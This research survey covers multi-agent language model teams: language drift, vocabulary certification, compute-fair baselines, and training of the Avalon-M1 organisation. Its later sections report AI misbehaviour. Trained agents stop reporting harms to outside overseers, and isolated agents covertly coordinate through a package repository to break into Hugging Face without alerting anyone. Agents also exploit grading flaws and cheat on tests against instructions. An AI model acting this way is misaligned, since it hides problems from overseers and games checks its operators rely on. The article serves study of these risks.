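Even the original partner could lose track of the code. The senders' notebooks show that some reassigned a message to a different object mid-run, which made the receiver's earlier experience with that message misleading. With 27 messages, the accuracy of agents with notebooks fell from 76.7% in rounds 101–150 to 65.3% in the last 50 rounds, and Talebirad and colleagues suggest that reassignment caused the drop. They did not test whether telling the sender to keep its meanings fixed would prevent it. They used one model and no more than three runs for most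 conditions, so the pattern is tentative.

### When reward changes the meaning of English

A team of language models starts with a shared human language, which should make its messages easier for outsiders to understand. Reward training can reduce this advantage by causing language drift, in which a model's use of words moves away from ordinary human usage.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift in two small translation networks, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. Both had learned from human translations. Lee and colleagues then rewarded the first network according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, while the second continued to learn from correct German translations. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation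 from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for fluent English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Added rewards for fluency and matching a picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

When only the German result was rewarded, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. Training only the second network already raised the German score by 6 points, so most of the improvement did not require drift. The changed English added about 2 more.

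The fluency reward is the probability that a separate language model gives to the English message. It favours grammatical sentences but doesn't ensure that they mean the right thing. In Lee and colleagues' illustration, a pair could use a fluent sentence about democracy to mean two elephants and a lion. The other added reward therefore depends on how well the message matches a photograph of the scene:

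R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(picture | English)

The weights β₁ and β₂ set the importance of the two additions. With both additions, the English recovered almost completely and the German was better than with the original reward alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additions narrow the search to useful messages. The second network had also been trained on English beforehand, so it could use a message in good English more easily. But the language model and the picture matcher were trained on additional data, which may explain part of the gain.

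### A theory of drift in reasoning models

Current reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, and their training often rewards only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied what this does to the reasoning text. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of a final answer. They define language drift as

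LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, π is the model's distribution over reasoning and answers, and P is the corresponding distribution for human language. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the model's probability for something people would write approaches zero.

The theory assumes that texts have a maximum length and that the model and human language both give every possible text a nonzero probability. It also assumes some answers are more likely to be correct than others. A reward-training run is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls, where the reward depends only on the answer. An imitation-training run is any sequence whose error on example texts never rises.

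Under these assumptions, Sullivan and Koller proved that drift has an upper limit under imitation training but not under reward training. Suppose people would write a certain explanation half the time. If the model's probability of writing it falls from one in ten to one in a million, the explanation's contribution to the divergence rises from 0.8 to 6.6. The reward can stay the same because it doesn't depend on the explanation. In imitation training, the same change would eventually increase the error on the examples.

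The theorem describes what can happen under reward training, not what usually happens. In practice, training starts from a model that already writes human language and changes it in small steps. Sullivan and Koller therefore add the hypothesis that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, and hardly occurs when reward only makes existing behaviour more frequent.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs per model for each type of training. Other models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer that the trained model had given. For Llama and Gemma, readers could follow the reasoning less well after reward training than after imitation training, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. This fits the hypothesis, because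 Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, but one exception among three models is weak evidence.

Reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were also worse than imitation-trained models at guessing from the reasoning of separately trained copies, which suggests that each copy's reasoning drifted in a different direction. These models had no partners during training, so private usage can develop even when no partner has to understand it.

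### Can messages stay readable without losing reward?

Sullivan and Koller argue that limiting drift must limit reward. They prove that for any limit on LD, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. But LD covers the answers as well as the reasoning, and a change in the answers alone is enough to prove the result.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. If a model writes the same reasoning but answers correctly 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 99.99%, its drift is 0.60. Drift rises even though the model has become more accurate and its reasoning is as readable as before.

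Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may lie entirely in the answers. They reply that when a model gives human-like wrong reasoning and then the right answer, on problems people get wrong, it has changed what the reasoning means. This is a fair point about copying typical human reasoning, but a model could also write a clear, correct argument that people rarely think of. Their definition would count this as drift, although people could read it easily. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that readability reduces reward, and Sullivan and Koller did not test it experimentally.

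Experiments differ on whether encouraging readable language improves performance. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, rewarding readable English also improved the German. Removing the readability term from Optima's hybrid version lowered its score on one set of questions. But Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. Penalizing the mixing made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance.

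One likely reason for the difference is that a teammate has to understand the messages but not the private reasoning. A teammate trained on human writing understands ordinary language from the start, so readable messages help the team. If the teammate also keeps learning, it can adapt to strange messages, and the reward for staying readable may weaken over time.

### Different models working together untrained

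Agents that talk in ordinary English may also fail to understand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked 32 language models to solve small mazes in pairs. Each agent received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk as they liked but had to agree on every move. As a baseline, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps.

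Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. In one conversation, the cause was that two copies of Grok 3 used different conventions despite having identical weights. One gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. Neither agent detected the mismatch at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are written the same way in both systems.

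The opening message often decided which convention a pair used. When OpenAI's o3 was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. The stronger model tended to copy its partner's vague style instead of correcting it. Davidson and colleagues then let o3 exchange only the first messages before a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini replaced it. A single opening message from o3, which defined the coordinates and asked for the missing cells, considerably improved the result. Bringing in o3 after a long exchange between weak models helped less.

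The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better. Mazes also require many correct steps, so misunderstood words account for only part of the gap. But pairs that took more care to establish a common description did better even after the researchers controlled for model family and maze length. An explicit agreement at the start is a much easier remedy than joint training, at least when the agents know what they need to agree on.

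### Certifying that two agents mean the same thing

Agents can also use the same word differently without any visible confusion. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing a shared vocabulary before two agents rely on it. For each term, both agents judge the same set of examples by accepting the term, rejecting it or staying neutral. A program counts the k examples on which both took a position and the share p̂ on which they contradicted each other. It then calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction:

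u = [ p̂ + z²/(2k) + z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The program certifies the term if u is below a chosen limit and the agents took positions on enough examples. With a limit of 5%, a term needs at least 52 comparisons even if the agents never contradict each other. The agents then use only certified terms for decisions that require agreement.

Schoenegger and colleagues tried this on two versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had trained to moderate content by different standards. Two of six terms passed, "benign" and "sensitive". Restricting the agents to these terms reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. The test used only 50 new examples, so with two terms the lower rate amounts to two or three disagreements at most. The restriction also removed "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator would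 almost certainly need.

The same trade-off was sharper in simulations. When two agents assigned meanings at random, certification cut disagreement from 40.7% to 1.8%, but in 95 of 100 runs it left them with no shared terms. Certification can identify terms that are safe to use, but it doesn't create agreement on the rest. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that one agent could adopt the other's meaning for a rejected term and repeat the test, which restored some vocabulary in a simulation.

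Certificates also become outdated if an agent continues to learn. When the researchers changed the meaning of a term after certification, disagreement on the certified vocabulary rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the changed term and brought the rate back to about 2%. A team still in reward training would need to be retested repeatedly. The tests also cover only single words, so two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree about which cases are "high-risk".

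## Does a trained team beat one agent with the same compute?

Comparing a team with best-of-N, in which one agent makes the same number of independent attempts, controls for the team's extra attempts. But a trained team may also do better because it writes more text or was trained on similar tasks.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Separating these explanations takes several baselines. *PACE* (2026), a protocol for evaluating teams, distinguishes comparisons with equal tokens from comparisons with equal numbers of agents. A trained team also needs a baseline with equal training:

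| What to hold equal | Baseline | What a remaining lead would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One agent that keeps working until it has written as much as the team | Dividing the work beats thinking for longer |
| Number of agents | The same number of agents working separately, with a vote or a selector choosing the answer | Communication beats extra attempts |
| Training | One agent trained on the same tasks with the same compute | Training for teamwork beats ordinary practice |

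Comparisons should measure time separately from token use. PACE gives a hypothetical example in which a team uses 7.2 times as many tokens as the single agent but needs only two rounds and 4.2 seconds.

Many comparisons of trained teams lack at least one of these controls. In AT-GRPO, for instance, the single agent had to choose moves directly, while the team could run code.

### Prompted teams under these controls

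Prompted teams often lose their advantage over a single agent when both get the same compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and several kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. Across three model families, the single agent matched or beat the teams.

The paper's explanation uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A message that an agent computes from its context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does:

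I(answer; message) ≤ I(answer; context)

An agent that reads everything therefore has at least as much information as one that reads a teammate's summary. But the theorem doesn't cover how well a model uses its information. A good summary could help a model that overlooks facts in a long prompt, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained team beats one agent.

Another experiment gave a team and a single agent the same number of model calls in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. According to *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), the team of a planner, an executor and a critic succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often than the single agent. That is about two of the 134 test tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.80). Under a looser budget that gave the team two to three times as much compute, both succeeded in 73.9%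 of tasks.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a model does when it has to share a problem with a copy of itself. The tests covered 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, meeting schedules and questions about family trees. The single agent received the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. In the paired version, each copy received part of the puzzle, and the two could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. Averaged over 11 models, the pair scored 28% lower than the single agent.

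To find the source of the loss, they also gave one agent both partial views and left it to combine them.

| Average score (maximum 1) | Spatial puzzles | Relational puzzles | Constraint puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both partial views | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two agents, one view each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

A single agent lost little performance when it combined the views itself, so 80% to 86% of the pairs' loss came from working through a conversation. Failed pairs often invented facts, did not ask for information they lacked, never wrote down a combined picture, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns when it listed its walls. Its partner never questioned the list, and the misplaced walls affected the route they agreed on.

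Some of this loss can be avoided without training. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the prompt, telling agents to cite a source for each claim, ask a specific question, summarise both views before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's result. The rules recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval 24% to 52%). They also shortened conversations from an average of 18.2 turns to 15.9.

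Sun and colleagues did not match token use between the pairs and the single agent, but the pairs could take many more turns, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain why they did worse. Each puzzle fits easily into one prompt, so the pairs had nothing to gain from splitting the work, and the study measures how much coordination hurts performance on problems that don't need a team. Stronger models lost less performance when paired, and two of them did better in pairs on the constraint puzzles.

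### When agents can verify each other's progress

Communication can help more on longer tasks with a visible score. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with equal numbers of independent agents. The agents were copies of a model with fixed weights and had no assigned roles. Team members shared files, a message log and a list of scores. They were prompted to start with different approaches and adopt a teammate's only if it was clearly better.

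One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games in which players have to work out the rules themselves. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely finishes any of them, though newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish them easily. The table shows the average share of trials in which at least one agent finished the whole game.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
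| Communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, so the first two rows do not compare them at equal compute. But matching a team took 13 or 33 independent agents, which used 3.8 or 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. Agents that communicated therefore needed fewer tokens for the same result when each agent had enough tokens, but below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the independent agents did better.

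The average comes from very few games. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 games, averaging a 50.0% success rate on those four, compared with 13.8% for five independent agents. In one game, none of 64 single agents succeeded, while the team finished it in 65% of trials.

Park and colleagues chose this game and one other for closer study because communication helped in both. They gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had, and it finished neither game. When they instead divided one agent's moves among five communicating agents, the team did worse than the single agent. Communication helps only when each member of the team has enough moves to explore.

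Their explanation for the gain is that agents can build on any teammate's confirmed progress. Suppose a task has m stages and agent i needs time X(i, j) for stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage alone, whereas a team can move on as soon as anyone completes the current stage:

T_independent = minᵢ Σⱼ X(i, j)

T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ X(i, j)

If one agent needs one hour for the first stage of a task and five for the second, and another needs four and two, each takes six hours alone. A team that shares its progress takes three hours, one for the first agent to finish the first stage and two for the second agent to finish the second. This simple model assumes that sharing is free, that agents keep searching in different ways, and that they can tell when a stage is complete. If they can judge only the final result, there is in effect one stage, and sharing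 progress saves no time.

Results are consistent with this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks where agents often lack a reliable measure of partial progress. One agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, a communicating pair solved 60.7%, and two independent agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either agent succeeded. The comparison slightly favours the independent agents, because the official grader picks the better of their two results, while the pair produces only one.

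On open-ended problems with a score that agents could query, teams did much better. In a task of packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, the best of 20 three-agent teams filled 94.5% of the area, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents. Both groups had 60 agents in total, running for the same time. One agent in the winning team sent a message proposing to place pieces where they touch the most neighbours, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from that message alone and made it fast enough to search more placements, and a third extended it to the edges of the rectangle.

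### How Avalon-M1 learns to run an organisation

These teams had no training for teamwork. In the largest test of joint training, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the company General Reasoning trained one model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The model has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. All the agents share these weights, so they differ only in their instructions and their experience within the task.

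The model first learned to imitate 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. Reinforcement learning then ran for 200 steps on tasks from 147 environments, including software projects, research, finance and games. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a task and a hiring budget between zero and eight. In a fifth of attempts the budget is zero, and the chief works alone.
2. The chief plans the work, hires specialists and describes each one's role. It can later hire or fire.
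3. The agents work in parallel on shared files. They post to channels, send direct messages and can read each other's full records. A message never interrupts its recipient, who sees it at the start of the next turn.
4. The attempt ends when the task is over, the chief finishes or time runs out.
5. The program adds up all the rewards that any agent earned and compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task, usually 16 in all. Every token that any agent wrote gets the same advantage.

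Zarov and colleagues used large batches to reduce the noise from undivided credit. The batches grew from about 3,200 attempts per training step to about 14,400. They doubt that large batches alone would be enough for organisations with hundreds of agents.

The recipe also pushes the chief to hire. If it fills fewer positions than the budget allows, the organisation loses

penalty = w × (hiring budget − specialists hired)

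where w depends on the environment. A chief that hires five specialists with a budget of eight loses 3w. The penalty ensures that the model practises working in a team, but it can also reward a hire that the task doesn't need. How many agents Avalon-M1 hires is therefore poor evidence of how many are useful.

Parallel work is useful when there is a deadline. Many of the tasks give reward for partial progress, such as the share of software tests passed so far, and the organisation keeps that reward when time runs out. Suppose one agent passes 10 tests an hour, while a team spends half an hour planning and then passes 20 an hour. With a two-hour deadline, the team passes 30 tests and the agent 20, but with a half-hour deadline, the agent passes five and the team none. Without a deadline, both could eventually pass every test and get the same reward.

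The time limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. In a typical step, 35% to 50% of attempts reached it. Attempts that finished sooner received no extra reward for doing so.

The average score on 16 benchmarks, across four hiring budgets including zero, rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. The model therefore improved when trained with an undivided advantage, though this average combines gains from better individual work and better teamwork.

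### Scores with equal tokens and equal numbers of agents

With a budget of eight hires, the trained organisation beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Its average gain over all 16 was 3.6 percentage points (p = 0.03). More than half of the net gain came from two benchmarks, one of olympiad proofs and one of professional work.

Zarov and colleagues then gave the single agent more compute in two ways. In the first, a long-thinking agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the second, eight agents worked independently, and another copy of the model read their work and selected one answer. The table shows some of the results as percentages, with averages over all 14 benchmarks that included both baselines.

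| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation, eight hires | One long-thinking agent | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
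| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On the 11 of these benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, long thinking recovered about four fifths of the gain. This comparison favours the organisation because it leaves out the benchmarks where the organisation did badly. Over all 14, the organisation's lead over the long-thinking agent shrinks to 0.4 points, and its lead over the independent agents is 0.8 points.

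The averages are small, but the results varied by task. The organisation did best on work that agents can divide and then combine, such as a professional assignment with several parts. Independent agents did best at finding obscure facts, where one lucky search is enough and the selector can recognise the answer. The independent agents would have done at least as well with a perfect checker instead of a selector, so these results do not show that the organisation would beat best-of-N.

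The organisation did worse than the single agent at coding, solving 41.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks against 48.3%, a difference of six tasks out of 89 in one run. The long-thinking agent did almost as badly as the organisation, so communication may not be the cause of the lower score. Smaller organisations sometimes did better than large ones. The model solved 35.3% of the software repairs with two hires and 23.5% with eight. Its best score on olympiad proofs was 45.2%, with four hires. The software-repair test has only 51 tasks, so these differences are uncertain too.

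The token comparison counts only the tokens agents write, not the messages and files that agents in an organisation have to read. All the scores come from General Reasoning's own evaluations, and most benchmarks had one run per task.

Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent with the same compute as a baseline, which they say they could not afford to do. The single agent in the table is the organisation's own model working alone, and about 90% of its training tokens came from teams. A model trained entirely on solo work might have scored higher, but nobody knows by how much.

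Results from two other models are indirect evidence that training helped with teamwork. In the same software, Nemotron 3 Super, which was built on the same base model as Avalon-M1, scored 2.7 points lower on average as an eight-hire organisation than as a single copy. Inkling Small, a larger model, scored 5.2 points lower. But neither model had practised with General Reasoning's tools for hiring and messaging, so Avalon-M1 may have learned to use these tools rather than to cooperate more generally. A test in unfamiliar software would help to distinguish the two.

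### The main advantage is time

An organisation can spend the same number of tokens in much less time. Zarov and colleagues estimated the difference by giving each agent its own clock and replaying the record of each attempt. A call to the model advances the clock by

seconds = new input tokens / 15,000 + output tokens / 50

Each tool run adds its duration to the agent's clock. When an agent receives a message from a teammate whose clock is ahead, the agent's clock moves forward to match. The time for the whole task is the latest clock time at the end.

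Suppose a chief writes 3,000 tokens of plans, two specialists then write 6,000 and 9,000 tokens in parallel, and the chief finishes with 1,500. At 50 tokens per second, ignoring time spent on input and tools, the team takes 60 + 180 + 30 = 270 seconds. One agent would need 390 seconds to write the same 19,500 tokens.

Over 12 benchmarks, the long-thinking agent took about three times as long as the organisation. It spent 132 minutes on an olympiad proof, compared with 48 for the organisation. The independent agents took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation on average, because the selector has to wait for the slowest of the eight and then read all their work. On Terminal-Bench, they took 106 minutes, compared with 32 for the organisation.

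Part of the threefold difference follows from the design, which made the long-thinking agent write as many tokens as the organisation, one after another, even if it would otherwise have stopped sooner. On most benchmarks, only 26% to 50% of the organisation's tokens were on its longest chain of dependent work, so writing them all in sequence would take two to four times as long. The more informative result is that the organisation could split its work this way without scoring lower on average.

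The times are also calculations that assume every agent can generate 50 tokens a second. A user with too little hardware to run nine agents at once would save less time. For tasks with an automatic checker, independent agents could stop as soon as one succeeded, which would narrow the gap with the organisation.

On very short tasks, the organisation has too little time to make up for the time it spends planning. On HealthBench, where an attempt lasts less than three minutes, it took three times as long as a single agent. In a separate test on research reports, the agents had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to gather material, and then the chief or single agent wrote the report with no time limit. The organisation did worse than the single agent with the three-minute limit and better with each of the longer ones.

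On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead. The eight-hire organisation finished slightly behind the single agent.

### What changed inside the organisation

Avalon-M1 also changed how it organised its work during training. Several of these changes appeared on tasks outside the training set. But they all come from one training run, in software that put a chief at the top from the start, so another run might have produced a different organisation.

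The chief increasingly hired leads, such as a lead engineer. In 15 software-building environments, leads rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. A lead made twice as many calls to production tools as the other specialists and spent only 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others, so leads did not act mainly as managers. Teammates read the lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's. On a chess engine project, one lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests passed and named the teammate working on each remaining group of failures.

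The division of work changed accordingly. Early in training, 71% of opening plans for software projects gave each specialist a component to build. By the end, only 36% did, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Having a single builder avoids having to fit separately written parts together, though Zarov and colleagues did not test how much the new division of work contributed to the scores.

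Peer review, in which an agent evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict, also became more common, rising from 40% to 67% of organisations. One proof relied on the claim that however the numbers 1 to 5 are divided into two colours, some colour contains two different numbers and their sum. A reviewer refuted the claim by putting 1, 2 and 4 in one colour and 3 and 5 in the other. The team submitted a different proof and received full marks. Reviews could also introduce errors, as when an agent in a chemistry task wrongly corrected a teammate's accurate description of a four-membered ring.

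The agents' private reasoning became more clipped and used "a", "an" and "the" less often. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the deadline encouraged shorter reasoning, but they did not compare training with and without a deadline.

Meanwhile, the organisations used more compute on communication in total, partly because the average attempt lengthened from 1.3 to 2.5 hours as the deadline moved. Communication per hour also rose, but that measure goes up whenever more agents are busy at once, even if each communicates no more than before.

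Larger organisations spent a larger share of their working time on coordination, from 12% with a budget of one specialist to 30% with eight. Zarov and colleagues compared this growth with two simple models. If every pair of n agents communicates and each link takes a fraction c of an agent's time, coordination takes up

c × (n − 1)

of the organisation's time. If agents communicate only along the lines of a hierarchy, there are n − 1 links, each occupying two agents, which gives

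2c × (n − 1) / n

Under a hierarchy, the share levels off as the organisation grows, and this model fits the data much better than one in which every pair of agents communicates. For nine agents, the hierarchy model predicts 28.7%, close to the measured 29.1%, while the best fit of the all-pairs model predicts about 38%.

Some coordination was useful. Among attempts at the same task, organisations that barely coordinated scored below average, as did those that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating. The best range was 5% to 15% of time for small teams and 15% to 20% for large ones.

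The amount of code grew much more slowly than the number of agents. It was roughly proportional to N^0.41 for N specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 for tasks that allowed many different solutions (about four times as much code from eight specialists) and 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification (about 1.9 times as much). Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, and N excludes the chief, which makes the growth look somewhat slower than it was.

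## What unwanted behaviour can a team reward teach?

Training on a team reward reinforces behaviour that raises the joint score and gives agents no reason to maintain behaviour the score omits. Agents can therefore become idle or drift into unreadable messages without losing reward. Team rewards may also affect whether agents report problems to people outside the team, because a score for finished work rarely counts such reports.

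Suppose an agent that notices a problem reports it with probability p and otherwise stays silent. If R_report and R_silent are the team's average rewards in the two cases, the policy gradient changes the log-odds of reporting in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (R_report − R_silent)

If reporting does not affect the reward, the expression is zero. Training then does nothing to maintain the habit of reporting, which can change as a side effect when the same weights are updated for other tasks. If reporting takes time, the expression is negative. For example, if a team working to a deadline passes ten tests an hour, a report that holds everyone up for three minutes loses the team half a test, so training makes the agent slightly less likely to report.

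### Refusing to do harm, but not reporting it

Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1, their jointly trained model, in three simulated scenarios. They ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points between training steps 50 and 200. The scenarios draw on a July 2026 incident that Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROVE*. In that incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during a cybersecurity evaluation used a package repository as a message board. Together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and none of them alerted a human.

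In the first scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee or report concerns to an independent inspector-general. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report and could also inform the regulator. In the third, other agents pressed the tested agents to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for an unsolvable task. The tested agents could alert the evaluation's staff.

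| Scenario | Refused to do harm | Reported it, step 50 | Reported it, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | All agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | All runs | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

Reporting collapsed by step 100 in the first scenario and by step 150 in the third, and never recovered in either. In the second scenario, it fell to between 36% and 38% around step 170, returned to 68% at step 190 and then dropped again. The overall change there was not statistically significant.

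The agents still noticed the problem after they had almost stopped reporting it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the staff in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, although almost none did so after step 150. The share of runs in which any agent considered it fell to 70% at step 200. The last three tests of this scenario are not fully comparable with the earlier ones, because a different version of the model played the agents that applied the pressure, but reporting had almost disappeared before that change.

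Meanwhile, the share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60% during training. Zarov and colleagues call the decline in outside reporting "organisational insularity". They hypothesise that agents learned to act only within the organisation because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside it, but they say their experiments do not isolate this cause.

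The decline could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the team reward, because there was no comparison with a model trained alone on the same tasks. The tests also began at step 50, so they don't show how often the model reported problems before reinforcement learning. All the results come from one training run.

### Cooperation that depends on trust

Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 on games it had not trained on to see whether a reward for joint results makes agents more cooperative in general, and the results were mixed.

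In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pool. The average contribution was 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. When agents could punish each other for giving too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

In a stag hunt, each of eight agents chooses between a small guaranteed payoff (the hare) and a larger one (the stag) that they receive only if at least six of them choose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. If the agents chose independently, a group would almost always succeed at 98% but only about 24% of the time at 56%. The actual groups still succeeded in about half the rounds, so cautious agents must have been concentrated in some groups. Agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff to explain their choice, but openly self-interested reasoning did not increase.

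Other games gave less cause for concern. Agents sharing a fishery requested close to the sustainable quota at every stage and never exhausted the stock. In a game with two competing groups, agents at first spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other group, but by the end of training they spent only 10% to 12%. They mostly kept the tokens they saved, and never put more than 1% into a pool that would have benefited everyone.

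The most extreme game put eight agents in a crew with enough air for six. Through step 190, enough agents always left in time. At step 200, two of the 30 crews drew lots to decide who would leave, but most of the agents chosen declined to go, and the air ran out.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. Agents cooperated when other agents could enforce it or when it benefited them within the game, but less when they had to trust each other. One possible reason is that a team reward removes conflicts of interest during training, so agents get little practice in trusting a partner that could gain by letting them down.

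### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Training can also teach agents to exploit a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a stricter definition that refers to training over time: the measured score rises while true performance falls. If a checker accepts a share p of answers and a fraction q of those are wrong, the share of correct accepted answers is

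p × (1 − q)

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 10% to 40%. The score improves by 20 points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 48%.

Zarov and colleagues audited Avalon-M1's training every one to three days and made 305 fixes to 114 sets of environment code. Many of these repaired ordinary faults, such as crashes and wrong grades. The flaws that agents could exploit fell into several groups:

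- In 60 environments, feedback or error messages revealed part of the reference answer.
- Some environments left the solution where agents could find it, for example in a project's version history or online.
- Programs that agents were supposed to write from scratch could pass the work to existing software.
- Programs could store the answers to known tests instead of computing them.
- In 16 environments, giving the same answer every time earned much of the available score.

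Agents often found another shortcut when one was removed. After the auditors cleaned the version history in a set of software repair tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

The more lasting repairs changed what an environment could reward. The researchers kept reference answers on a separate server, added hidden tests to the workspace only at grading, and limited feedback to correctness, scores and counts. They also restricted internet access, checked how agents built their programs, and sometimes generated new tests for each submission. Some of these protections blocked honest work and had to be corrected.

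To stop constant answers from earning credit, they used scores that correct for chance. One of them, Youden's J, is

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A program that rejects every case scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, even if 93% of the cases are invalid, as in one part of a graphics task. Before the fix, programs that always reported failure scored 0.71 to 0.76 on that part, while the best honest program scored 0.37.

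All these flaws could mislead a single agent too, and the audit does not show that organisations exploited them more. But when agents share an advantage, one agent's successful shortcut also reinforces its teammates for staying silent about it.

### Cheating can spread without training

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other while their weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied released models without training them on a team reward. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

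In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Most of the difference came from a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when teams were not given it, only 4 of 68 members did.

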